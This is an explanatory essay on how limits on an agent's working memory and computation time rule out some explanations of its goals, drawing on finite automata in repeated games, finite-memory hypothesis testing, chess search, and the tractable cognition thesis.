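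Three bits have eight settings, and the robot already uses all of them to tell the distances from 0 to 7 apart. After eight steps its memory must be in the same setting as after some shorter walk, so it will walk back too short a distance. The observer can work this out without ever seeing a walk of eight steps. The limit doesn't determine how far short the robot will stop, because that depends on its counter:

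| Steps out | Steps back, exact count | Steps back, counter sticks at 7 | Steps back, counter returns to 0 after 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 2 |

Suppose the robot now walks ten steps out and stops three steps short of the charger on its way back. The memory limit rules out the explanation that it knows how far away the charger is and prefers to stop three steps short after a long walk, because the robot has no setting left for the distance 10. It may still want to reach the charger but have lost count, or it may want to save its battery by never walking more than seven steps back. Both of these explanations fit in three bits, so the limit rules out neither.

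Friedman could reply that an as-if explanation only has to work over a certain range. If the corridor is five steps long, "it walks back as far as it came" is always right, and is shorter than a description of the counter. That's fair, but observers also need to know where the range ends. They can work out from the memory limit that it ends at seven steps, whereas someone who ignored the mechanism would only find out when the robot failed.

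### The agent's budget and the observer's

The observer also needs memory and time to compute predictions from an explanation. In the comments under Rogers's first post, a reader pointed out that simplicity and power can't be all that matters, or the Standard Model (physicists' theory of particles and forces) would be far more relevant to ethics than it is. Rogers agreed that the Standard Model would be a very good explanation of any behaviour by the post's criteria, and that nobody could compute its predictions.

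That objection is about the observer's memory and time limits. The agent's limits don't rule out an explanation from physics, because a mouse's atoms obey the laws of physics without the mouse calculating anything. In the robot's case, the agent's limits are tighter than the observer's. An observer can easily keep a count of ten steps on paper, and may therefore credit the robot with a count that it has no room to store.

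Rogers set the problem aside, expecting that if explanations by goal were harder to compute than explanations by algorithm, the difference would be fairly uniform. That seems doubtful. An observer can predict a chess program that searches two moves ahead by running a copy of it. But to predict it from the goal of winning and the assumption of perfect play, the observer might have to search the game to its end.

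In other cases, predicting behaviour from the goal takes much less computation. Dennett imagined a woman on the phone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home for dinner, to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who predicted only from physics would have to follow a vast number of particles to reach the same conclusion.

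A commenter on Rogers's second post proposed a way to build the agent's budget into the explanation. Rogers calls the observer's model of the world the *base model*, and the model that the observer attributes to the agent the *explainer model*. The commenter suggested that the explainer model and the goal should fit inside the base model, which contains no goals of its own. That is, it should be possible to map them into the base model and then recover them exactly. The commenter thought this restriction would have "some teeth" if everything is finite.

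The robot shows how that might work. If the base model represents the robot's count as three memory cells, an explainer model that distinguishes nine distances won't fit, because two of the distances would map to the same setting of the cells and couldn't be recovered from it. But a base model usually includes the agent's surroundings, and a model of the whole corridor can represent every distance. To work as a memory limit, the test would have to use only the part of the base model that describes the agent.

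Even then it may leave several goals. In the commenter's example, one observer explains a thermostat as wanting to control the temperature of a room, and another explains it as wanting to control that of the whole house. Each explanation would have its own small mapping.

A bigger difficulty is that the observer chooses the mapping. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1980s that an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton under a contrived enough mapping. To rule this out, the proposal would need to require that the states that encode the goal also cause the agent's actions, which would bring it close to Xu's mechanistic reading.

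### Whether a known limit makes goals objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard reject objective measures of goal-directedness. They argue that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system, and that the fit depends on how the modeller defines goals and agents. Known limits on an agent's memory and time help address some of their arguments more than others.

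Several of their examples concern the difference between wanting something and being able to get it. Suppose that a black hole replaces the cheese in a mouse's maze, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Wandering at random then reaches the black hole as well as any other behaviour would, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it was trying to get there. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero on their measure for any utility it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this result covers the black hole depends on how one formalises the case. They see more promise in a method by Everitt and colleagues, which first tests what an agent can do and then compares its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow.

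A memory limit would be a useful check on such tests. An agent may do badly on a test because it isn't trying, but the number of bits it has doesn't depend on its effort. The limit also deals with another of their examples, a stone in place of the mouse, since a stone has no working memory for planning a route to the cheese. It doesn't help with the black hole example, because the mouse has enough memory to steer, even though nothing it could compute would change where it ends up.

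Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely an observer should describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or just to claim it for later. It is generally hard to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition added. A memory limit restricts how detailed the goal can be. If a mouse can store three bits about what it has smelled, it can distinguish at most eight kinds of cheese from memory, so its choice can't depend on remembering ten independent features. But "any cheese" and "any cheese except cream cheese" differ by only one yes-or-no distinction, and three bits are enough for either goal.

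Their argument about several agents is partly about how much computation is needed. When two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. One mouse may then need to model how the other models it, and so on. The computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness becomes intractable once agents influence each other.

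That burden falls on the observer, but the agents' own limits may reduce it. If each nested model takes 100 bits and a mouse has 250 bits of memory, the mouse can hold only two models at once, so the observer can ignore explanations that require it to hold three. A mouse that reused the same storage for each level could handle more levels, but would need more time.

Known limits on memory and time don't refute the central claim that the choice of formal model shapes the result. An observer can count an agent's bits of memory without a score, but the count depends on where the observer draws the agent's boundary, as with the shopper's written list. A mouse that follows its own scent back through the maze keeps part of its route on the floor. Observers who disagree about whether the floor is part of the mouse's memory will also disagree about which procedures the mouse can run.

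## What a memory limit excludes

Once an observer has decided where an agent ends and counted its bits of working memory, they can rule out some behaviour. An agent with $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ states. A deterministic agent always responds in the same way to the same input in the same state, so the number of states limits what it can do.

### Counting states

If an agent has $b$ bits of memory and its input never changes, as with a robot watchman in a dark and silent building, it returns to an earlier state after at most $2^b$ steps. It then repeats the same cycle until something around it changes. Suppose the robot changes state once a minute, and its owner claims that it aims to ring a bell once a day, or every 1,440 minutes. A robot with ten bits has only 1,024 states, so its longest possible cycle is about 17 hours and it cannot keep to that schedule. A robot with 11 bits has 2,048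 states, so the owner's claim could be true.

The same reasoning works when the input varies. Like the robot in the corridor, a deterministic agent that ends up in the same state after two histories can't treat them differently afterwards, so histories that call for different later behaviour need different states. Histories that never call for different behaviour can be grouped together and share a state, and the number of these groups is the smallest number of states that can carry out the policy. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the corresponding theorem for automata in the late 1950s. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives a version for repeated games, in which the smallest automaton for a strategy has one state for each distinct continuation of the strategy that past play can produce.

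The memory an agent needs depends on how many cases it must tell apart, not on how long its history is. A doorkeeper who only has to report whether an odd or even number of people have entered needs one bit, flipped at each arrival, even if a million people come. Repeating back an arbitrary string of $n$ binary digits takes $n$ bits, because each of the $2^n$ possible strings calls for a different reply. Repeating back a ten-digit telephone number takes 34 bits. If an agent with 20 bits seems able to repeat any such number, either the numbers it has heard came from a list of about a million or fewer, or it has memory that the observer missed.

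A limit on bits also differs from a limit on how far back an agent can look. The doorkeeper's single bit can hold a fact for years. An agent that remembers its last 100 observations perfectly uses far more than one bit, but may lose the same fact after 100 more observations. A language model's context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, limits how far back it can look.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

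In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) analyses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. In any single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but players who meet repeatedly can punish each other for defecting.

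With one bit of memory, a deterministic player can carry out only 26 different policies in the repeated game. These include always cooperating, always defecting, tit for tat (cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move), and *grim* (cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever). In a game of just five rounds, a player with unlimited memory has about 2.1 billion policies, because it can choose either action after each of the 31 sequences of moves it may have seen from the other player (counting the empty one).

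Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds against a grim opponent and cares only about its own payoff. Its best plan is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. That earns $99\times 2+3=201$, one more than cooperating throughout. The opponent cooperates in every round before the last, so the agent's input never changes and the agent has to count rounds. If it were in the same state before round 30 as before round 50, it would defect in round 80. The agent therefore needs a different state for each of the 100 rounds, which takes seven bits of memory. In general, cooperating for $T-1$ rounds against a cooperating opponent and then defecting in round $T$ takes at least $T$ states.

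An agent with six bits has 64 states. It can first defect no later than round 64, which would earn it at most 129 in total, because the opponent would defect from round 65 on. It does better to cooperate to the end and earn 200. An observer who sees it cooperate in round 100 may attribute this to goodwill, but a selfish agent that couldn't count to 100 would do the same. A shorter game might distinguish the two explanations. Six bits are enough to count to 20, so if the agent knows that the game lasts 20 rounds and still cooperates in the last one, selfishness becomes less likely.

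That argument relies on an opponent with a fixed strategy. If both players choose strategies in their own interest and have unlimited memory, they defect in every round of any *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Both will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In 1985 Neyman stated that limited memory can change this outcome. For any whole number $k$ and a sufficiently long game of $T$ rounds, if both players' automata have between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$ states, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within $1/k$ of the payoff from full cooperation.

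With $k=10$ and a million rounds, the upper limit allows each player about 199 bits of memory, although counting the rounds takes only 20. (The theorem doesn't specify whether a million rounds is long enough for it to apply.) Players with far more memory than counting requires may still cooperate, because cooperation can itself use up memory. For example, each player might have to repeat a long, arbitrary pattern of moves, with the other punishing any mistake. A player that uses nearly all its states for the pattern has too few left to count the rounds as well.

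So an observer can't conclude that an agent with 20 bits cooperated out of goodwill just because it could have counted to 100. Neyman (1998) emphasises in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata* that the players in these results are entirely selfish. But the memory limit doesn't predict cooperation either, since defecting throughout remains an equilibrium. The usual conclusion, that selfish players defect in every round, returns if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, 100 bits are enough, because a player has fewer than $2^{100}$ possible sequences of the other's moves to respond to.

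Rubinstein reached nearly the opposite result by assuming that players prefer to use less memory. His players can use automata of any finite size in an endless game. They care first about their average payoff, but if two automata give the same payoff, they prefer the one with fewer states. If both players use grim, neither ever defects, so neither uses its punishing state, and each can save a state by dropping it. But a player without a punishing state cooperates whatever happens, so the other does better by defecting, and full cooperation can't last.

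Rubinstein proved that only two kinds of outcome can survive when selfish players also try to use as few states as possible. Either both players always defect, or they take turns exploiting each other, which earns each of them an average of 1 if the turns are equal. Taking turns survives because the players use all their states to keep their place in the sequence, and can also use them to punish each other. An observer might attribute this alternation to a sense of fairness, although the players care only about their own payoffs and about using few states. Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, extended the analysis to players who weigh payoff against complexity.

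The observer therefore needs to know whether the agent has a fixed amount of memory or is penalised for each state it keeps. Rubinstein had doubts about details of his model and called its measure of complexity naive. The measure counts states but leaves out how hard it is to work out which one comes next.

Memory limits can also make an agent lose a game it is trying to win. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Neyman's survey includes a theorem by Ben-Porath for players who may pick their automata at random before the game starts. If the larger automaton's number of states doesn't grow exponentially with the smaller one's, the player with fewer states can still nearly break even in a long game. With an exponential advantage, the player with more states can eventually work out the other's repeating sequence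 of moves and win almost every round. An observer who knew only the score might conclude that the other player was trying to lose.

### Errors that more evidence does not correct

An agent with few states can keep making mistakes however much it observes. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, studied an agent that has to decide which of two hypotheses is true. For example, it may know that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. It updates its state after each flip by a rule that doesn't change over time, and each state comes with a guess. An agent with unlimited memory could keep a tally of heads and tails, and its chance of error would shrink towards zero. With $m$ states, the lowest long-run error that any rule can reach or approach is

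$$P^*=\frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1\gamma^{m-1}}-1}{\gamma^{m-1}-1}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the probabilities of the two hypotheses before any flips, and $\gamma$ measures how far apart a single flip can pull them. If heads has probability $p_0$ under one hypothesis and a smaller probability $p_1$ under the other, then

$$\gamma=\frac{p_0(1-p_1)}{p_1(1-p_0)}.$$

For the coin above, $\gamma=(0.6\times 0.6)/(0.4\times 0.4)=2.25$. When the hypotheses start out equally likely, the formula reduces to $P^*=1/(\gamma^{(m-1)/2}+1)$. It gives these minimum errors:

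| Working memory | States | Heads 60% or 40% | Heads 51% or 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 40% | 49% |
| 2 bits | 4 | 22.9% | 47.0% |
| 3 bits | 8 | 5.5% | 43.0% |
| 4 bits | 16 | 0.23% | 35.4% |
| 6 bits | 64 | below 0.000001% | 7.4% |

An observer can use the table to test a claim about an agent's memory. If an agent supposedly has three bits of memory but errs only 2% of the time on the first coin, it must be using something else as well. An error rate above the minimum is less informative, because the agent may be using its memory badly. The formula describes the long run, but an observer sees only a finite number of flips. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz write in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) that they know of no non-trivial problem for which anyone has worked out the full trade-off between memory and number of observations.

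An agent with its eight states arranged in a row moves one place up on heads and one place down on tails, and guesses "60%" in the upper half. Errors arise because the agent can't record more heads once it reaches the top state. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, calls this rule a saturable counter. It errs 16.5% of the time on the first coin.

A better rule changes only what the agent does in the top and bottom states. On tails in the top state, it moves down with only a small probability, and on heads in the bottom state, it moves up with only a small probability. It then spends nearly all its time in these two states, with about 17 times as long in the right one as in the wrong one, which brings the error close to 5.5%. No single rule is best, because an even smaller chance of leaving would always bring the error slightly closer to 5.5%.

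An agent that uses its limited memory well looks stubborn, because it reaches a firm opinion and then ignores most of the evidence against it. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2014) develops this into an account of human bias. In Wilson's model, a decision-maker sees a series of signals that has a fixed probability of ending after each one. When the signals end, it chooses between two actions. The decision-maker reasons correctly about probabilities but can remember only which of a fixed number of memory states it is in. Wilson works out the best rule by treating each memory state in each period as a separate player, where all the players want the same outcome.

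The best rule in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* produces several familiar biases, including confirmation bias (a tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing opinion) and the polarisation of beliefs. To see how polarisation can happen, suppose two agents sit at opposite ends of the row of states, and each leaves its end with probability 1% when a contrary flip comes. They watch the same 20 flips, ten heads and ten tails, so each sees ten pieces of evidence against its opinion. The chance that neither has moved by the end is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. An observer could easily think that both believe what they want to believe.

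An agent with limited memory may do best by ignoring evidence altogether. Suppose that, before any flips, the coin is 19 times as likely to be the 60% one. With two bits of memory, the flips can shift the odds by a factor of at most $2.25^3\approx 11.4$, which is too little to make the other hypothesis more likely, so the agent should guess "60%" every time and be wrong 5% of the time. With three bits the limit is about 292, so the agent should use the flips, which can reduce its error to about 2.2%.

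An agent can therefore persist in an error without preferring it. The two-bit agent behaves exactly like one that just likes saying "60%". An observer could give it a notepad, or start it on a coin that is equally likely to be of either kind. If it then begins to respond to the flips, that supports the memory explanation, because an agent that just liked saying "60%" should keep saying it.

This explanation risks becoming too flexible. In Wilson's model, limited memory makes people slow to change their minds. In Sung's *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (2022), imprecise memory makes forecasters overreact to news and disagree even when they have seen the same data. Both models may be right about different tasks. But an observer who can choose between them after seeing the behaviour could attribute either stubbornness or overreaction to memory limits, so the observer has to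 choose the model based on what they already know about how the agent stores information.

### Randomness in place of memory

To follow the near-optimal rule for the coin, an agent must be able to act at random, because it has to ignore most contrary flips without counting them. Randomness can save a lot of memory. Hellman and Cover (1971) proved in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any number of states $m$, there are problems on which every deterministic $m$-state agent does little better than guessing, while a randomized two-state agent is almost always right.

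For example, suppose an agent has to tell a working machine from a faulty one by a rare click. A working machine clicks in one second out of a million on average, and a faulty one in one second out of a thousand. A deterministic agent with eight states could count seven seconds from each click and say "faulty" during that time. But a faulty machine has clicked within the last seven seconds only about 0.7% of the time, so the agent nearly always says it is working. The watchman robot had the same problem, since a long silence is a constant input.

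A random agent needs only two states, "faulty" and "sound". It switches to "faulty" at every click. In each silent second it switches back with a probability of about 1 in 32,000, so it forgets a click after about nine hours on average. A faulty machine usually clicks again long before that, and a sound one usually doesn't. The agent is wrong about 3.1% of the time with either machine.

A deterministic agent can match a random one by using a longer timer. With 12 bits it can count 4,095 seconds from each click, and it errs about 1% of the time on average. Hellman proved that for every problem of this kind, a fixed number of extra bits makes the best deterministic rule better than the best random one, however many bits the random agent has. For the coin that lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, one extra bit is enough, because a saturable counter with 16 states errs 3.8% of the time and no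 random rule with eight states gets below 5.5%.

The two results are consistent because the number of extra bits depends on the problem. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, 2020) found that the gap can also be unbounded when measured by how quickly the two kinds of agent improve with each added state.

An observer who has proved that a task takes 12 bits should therefore check whether the proof covers agents that use randomness. The memory needed to produce the randomness matters too. An agent that has only a fair coin can produce a probability of about 1 in 33,000 by checking whether 15 tosses in a row land heads, but it needs about four bits to count the tosses. If it gets the same probability from a physical process, such as thermal noise in a circuit, its memory doesn't have to hold those bits. Hellman noted that ordinary digital computers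 have no natural source of randomness.

### Clocks, notes and other players

An agent can also get around a memory limit by using something outside itself. In the 100-round game, a display of the current round number would remove the need to count. The agent would then need only one state to follow the rule "cooperate unless the display shows 100". The number of states a policy requires depends on what the agent can see.

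An outside clock can greatly reduce the memory an agent needs. Berg and colleagues point out that an agent whose rule may change over time can decide between two hypotheses with arbitrarily little error using just three states. The clock can, for example, mark out longer and longer stretches of coin flips, so the agent only has to remember its current guess and whether the present stretch has been all heads. Berg and colleagues consider such results absurd as measures of memory and generally exclude outside clocks. An agent that keeps its own clock for $n$ observations needs about $\log_2 n$ extra bits, or about 20 for a million observations.

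A clock holds only the time, whereas an agent can write anything in a note and read it back later. A Turing machine is a finite automaton that reads and writes on an unlimited tape, and some with only four internal states can run any computer program. So if an agent has unlimited paper and time, counting the bits inside it won't exclude any computable procedure. As with the shopper's list, the observer has to count everything the agent can write and read back, including less obvious notes such as a chair left facing the door.

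Removing an agent's external notes is a practical way to test whether it relies on them. A robot that returns to its charger by following chalk marks it made on the way out will get lost if someone wipes the floor, but a robot that counts its steps internally won't be affected.

Other agents can also serve as memory. Rubinstein found that when players try to use fewer states, both change their actions at the same moments. If one player's action changed while the other's stayed the same, the second player would be using a state only to count rounds. It could drop that state and use the first player's change as its signal instead. Each player may therefore have too few states to produce its part of the sequence with a partner that behaves differently. An observer who tested one of them against a partner that always cooperated could underestimate what it does in the real game.

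### Memory for the goal, for beliefs and for search

An agent may need memory to hold its goal, to keep track of the world, or to work out what to do, and a memory limit can affect each of these differently. Suppose a delivery robot has to reach one of 1,024 rooms, and someone specifies the room at the start of each trip. Storing the room number takes ten bits. Keeping track of the robot's own position takes another ten, unless it can read the numbers on the doors. If it plans a route by searching a map and marking every room it has considered, the marks take 1,024 bits. A robot with 64 bits of memory can't do that search, but it may still reach its goal by another method, just as a person can get through some mazes by keeping one hand on the wall.

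An observer can't exclude a goal just because its description is longer than the agent's working memory, unless the agent has to receive or revise that goal while it acts. A thermostat, for example, needs no working memory for its goal. In a simple mechanical one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. A screw sets the temperature at which this happens. If the heating comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21, the thermostat needs one bit to record whether the heating is on when the temperature is in between. Nothing that it can change while it runs represents 20 degrees. A digital thermostat may store that number in program memory, which a count of working memory leaves out.

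The goal affects what the agent has to keep track of. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over experiences, and group together distributions that are equally preferred. An agent doesn't have to tell apart distributions in the same group. If the goal is to reach the exit of a maze, for instance, two ways of behaving that are equally likely to lead there count as the same.

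This grouping doesn't measure memory, however, because an agent may care about a difference that it doesn't need to remember. Someone who wants as many coins as possible prefers 1,000 coins to 999 but will pick up the next coin in either case, so they don't need to keep count. Someone who wants exactly 1,000 coins has to know when to stop, and if they can't look into the bag, they need 1,001 memory states, which takes ten bits. If an agent with six bits keeps collecting past 1,000, it may want as many coins as possible, or it may want a limited number but be unable to count that far. If it stops at exactly 1,000 in every trial, the observer should look for a signal that triggers the stop.

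Amir and colleagues also show that a limit can put a goal out of an agent's reach, but they limit how far the agent's policy departs from its default behaviour, not its working memory. In a simulated random walk of 30 steps, an agent with a limit of one bit per step can reach the desired result when the target region is centred 2 units to the right of the start, but not when it is centred at 2.5. The remedy is to give the agent an intermediate goal that it can reach first. The one-bit limit doesn't mean that the agent has two memory states, since a policy that departs a long way from the default may need no memory at all.

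### Whether any small agent could do the task

To rule out an explanation that assumes the agent achieves its goal, an observer has to show that no agent within the memory limit could achieve it. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003) studied how hard such questions are in general in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*. Given a description of an environment and a set of goal states, they ask whether some agent is certain to reach a goal state within a fixed number of actions. The environment's responses may be unpredictable and may depend on everything that has happened so far.

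A *reactive* agent chooses its action from the current state of the environment alone. A *$k$-reactive* agent uses the last $k$ states and the actions between them. Suppose a door opens only if someone presses a red button and then a green one, and nothing visible changes in between. A reactive agent can't open the door because it will press the same button every time, but a 2-reactive agent can because it remembers whether it has just pressed the red button.

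Even for reactive agents, an observer may have a lot to check. An environment with 20 states and four actions has $4^{20}$ possible reactive agents, or about 1.1 trillion. Laurence and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete if the environment is deterministic. An observer can check a proposed agent quickly, but no known method finds a suitable one quickly in every case. If the environment is unpredictable, the question is harder, because checking a single agent means considering everything the environment might do. It is then complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class one level above NP. The same results hold for $k$-reactive agents with any fixed $k$.

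For agents that remember everything, the question in unpredictable environments is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Most researchers think this makes it harder still. Stewart found in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* that the question remains PSPACE-complete even with three environment states and two actions, because the number of possible histories is still enormous. A known limit on the agent's memory therefore also makes the observer's question easier, though it is still difficult in the worst case. An observer studying one small environment may be able to check every candidate.

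If the check finds no suitable agent, the observer can conclude only that an agent with that little memory isn't certain to reach the goal. The agent may still pursue the goal and reach it most of the time. For example, a door might open only after three presses in the right order. If a 2-reactive agent opens it on nine days out of ten, the observer can't conclude that the agent wants the door to stay shut on the tenth.

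## What a time limit excludes

Rogers's second LessWrong post compares two imaginary chess programs, Deep Blue and Shallow Green. Deep Blue is much stronger, partly because it searches further ahead and partly because it judges the positions it reaches more accurately. An ideal player would judge a position by its chances of winning across all possible continuations, while a simple one might just count the pieces. Rogers thought that search would be easy to include in an explanation, because the maximum number of positions a program can examine per move is a single number. An observer who knows that number can rule out any search that exceeds it.

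### How far a chess program can search

Suppose every position offers 35 legal moves, roughly the average in real games. A single move by one side is called a *ply*. There are 35 possible sequences of one ply, 1,225 of two, and so on. An exhaustive search examines them all.

Most programs save time by *pruning*, or skipping sequences of moves that can't affect their choice. A program might find that its first candidate move keeps the game level, but that the opponent has a reply to the second that wins the program's queen. It can skip the other replies to the second move, which is already worse than the first. This pruning always leads to a move as good as the one an exhaustive search would find. It saves the most time when the program examines the strongest moves first.

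| Plies | Final positions, exhaustive search | Final positions, ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 5 | 53 million | 44,099 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 10 | 2.8 million billion | 105 million |
| 12 | 3.4 billion billion | 3.7 billion |

A program that can examine a billion positions per move can finish five plies of search without pruning and about half of the sixth. With ideal pruning it can finish ten. Searching ten plies without pruning would take nearly three million times as many positions as it has time to examine, so an observer can reject the claim that it did so. The time limit doesn't rule out that the program searched ten plies with pruning, or that it wants to win.

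Judging each position takes time too. Suppose a program can take a billion elementary steps per move. If it judges a position by counting the pieces, which takes 100 steps, it can examine ten million positions, enough for an exhaustive search of four plies. If it uses a more careful judgement that takes 100,000 steps, it can examine only 10,000 positions, enough for two plies. The program can search four plies exhaustively or use the careful judgement, but the time limit excludes doing both together.

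A known limit also changes what a program's mistakes reveal about its goal. As with the wasp, an observer who ignores Shallow Green's limits may conclude from its losses that it is trying to lose. Suppose it can examine 50,000 positions per move, so that it can cover three plies exhaustively or five with ideal pruning. To be sure of seeing a trap that closes after seven plies, it would have to examine at least 1.5 million positions. If it falls into that trap, the mistake is little evidence that it wants to lose. Allowing checkmate on the very next move would be much better evidence, since a two-ply search is enough to see it coming. (Working out the depth of search from the moves themselves is a harder problem.)

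### Why lower bounds on time exclude less

An observer can prove by counting states that ten bits are too few to time a day in minutes, whatever program the agent runs. Minimum time requirements can be proved just as firmly, but most of the proven requirements are modest. For example, an agent that wants the lowest of 1,000 prices in no particular order has to read all 1,000, because any price it skipped might be the lowest. If it has time to read only 500, it can't be sure of buying at the lowest price.

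For many harder problems, the argument for a large lower bound depends on an unproved conjecture. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, much as a person can see at a glance whether a jigsaw has been assembled correctly. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no polynomial-time method exists for any NP-hard problem. But nobody has proved this, and in 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel speculated in a letter to John von Neumann that a manageable amount of computation might settle a wide range of mathematical questions. An observer who rejects an explanation because it requires the agent to solve an NP-hard problem quickly is relying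 on the conjecture.

Even if the conjecture is true, it is only about the worst case. Computer scientists have proved that Tetris is NP-hard, even for a player who only wants to come close to the best score. Their proof translates difficult logic problems into sequences of blocks. Those sequences are designed to be hard, but players normally get random ones, which may be much easier.

Many of these results also apply only as inputs grow. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that the time needed to play perfect chess on an $n$-by-$n$ board grows exponentially with $n$. Their proof doesn't establish how long perfect play takes on an ordinary board. An ordinary board has only finitely many positions, so a large enough machine could store the best move for each.

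Lower bounds on time can also depend on the type of machine. To check whether a word of $n$ letters reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with a single tape needs a number of steps proportional to $n^2$, because it has to carry information between the ends of the word. An ordinary computer needs only about $n/2$ comparisons. This difference is important to an observer whose agent has 1,000 steps, though it hardly matters to someone asking whether the time grows exponentially. It isn't obvious what counts as a step in a brain, where billions of cells work at once. It is clearer in a neural network with a fixed number of layers, which performs the same number of operations in sequence for every input.

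Randomness is probably less of a problem for time limits than for memory limits. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1997 that, under a plausible assumption, a computer can generate its own substitutes for random bits. Random methods would then save at most a polynomial factor in time.

### Stored answers

An agent can save time by looking up answers instead of working them out. Shallow Green makes up for its weak search with a small database of endgames, and in those positions it may play perfectly while hardly searching. An observer who saw it play only these positions would overestimate how well it searches.

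Perfect chess shows why the observer has to apply the two limits together. A program with unlimited time needs little working memory. It can follow one sequence of moves to the end of the game, back up, and try the next, storing only the current sequence. If the game ends automatically after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, no sequence lasts longer than about 12,000 moves, counting each side's separately. At eight bits per move, storing it takes about 100,000 bits. A program with unlimited program memory needs very little time, because it can look up the best move in a table of every position. So neither a tight time limit nor a tight memory limit excludes perfect chess on its own. Any real machine has both limits, and together they exclude both methods.

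A task may also have methods that need a moderate amount of both time and memory. Suppose a code has $10^{12}$ possible keys. An agent could try every key, which takes up to $10^{12}$ steps, or look the key up in a complete table with $10^{12}$ entries. In 1980 Hellman found a method that needs only about $10^8$ steps and $10^8$ entries, although it doesn't always succeed. An observer who considered only the first two methods would wrongly conclude that an agent with a billion steps and a billion entries had no realistic chance of breaking the code.

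Preparing the table for Hellman's method takes about $10^{12}$ steps, but this can happen before the agent acts, and someone else can do it. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, consider whether such advance work could rescue psychological theories that attribute impossibly long calculations to people. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford had suggested that evolution or learning might build the best behaviour into people, who would then act as if they had calculated it.

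That could mean that evolution has settled which function the mind computes, but the mind would still have to compute it. Or it could mean that evolution has worked out the answer for every input, so the mind only has to retrieve it. Retrieval would avoid the time limit, but van Rooij and colleagues consider it very unlikely for most human abilities, because people can deal with an unlimited variety of new sentences, objects and arguments.

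The argument holds as long as there are too many possible inputs to store, even though no person meets an unlimited variety of anything in one lifetime. A vocabulary of 1,000 words can form $10^{30}$ ten-word strings. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, there would be $10^{18}$ to store, at least a thousand times the number of connections in a human brain on common estimates.

### The tractable cognition thesis

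Cognitive scientists who accept the tractable cognition thesis reject any theory that credits people with computations no procedure could finish in a realistic time. The philosopher Marcello Frixione argued for this constraint in 2001, and *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) applied it to theories at Marr's computational level. In Frixione's view, the constraint limits the abilities a mind could have at all, so a theorist can't set it aside by saying the theory describes ideal performance.

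The constraint would affect many theories. In tutorial slides, van Rooij (2018) describes intractability as ubiquitous and lists models of analogy, belief revision, categorisation, decision-making and language, including Bayesian decision-making. Goal explanations often use a Bayesian planner, in which the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and then takes the action with the best expected result. If the thesis is right, people don't always do this exactly, whatever their goals are.

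On the usual definition, a function is tractable if some procedure computes it in polynomial time. Van Rooij argues that this may be too strict and could lead researchers to discard true theories. The proposed replacement is *fixed-parameter tractability*. A problem has this property for some feature of its inputs, $k$, if there is a procedure that solves it in a time of at most

$$f(k)\cdot n^c,$$

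where $n$ is the size of the input, $c$ is a constant, and $f$ can be any computable function, even one that grows very fast. People could then solve large instances of an NP-hard problem as long as $k$ stayed small.

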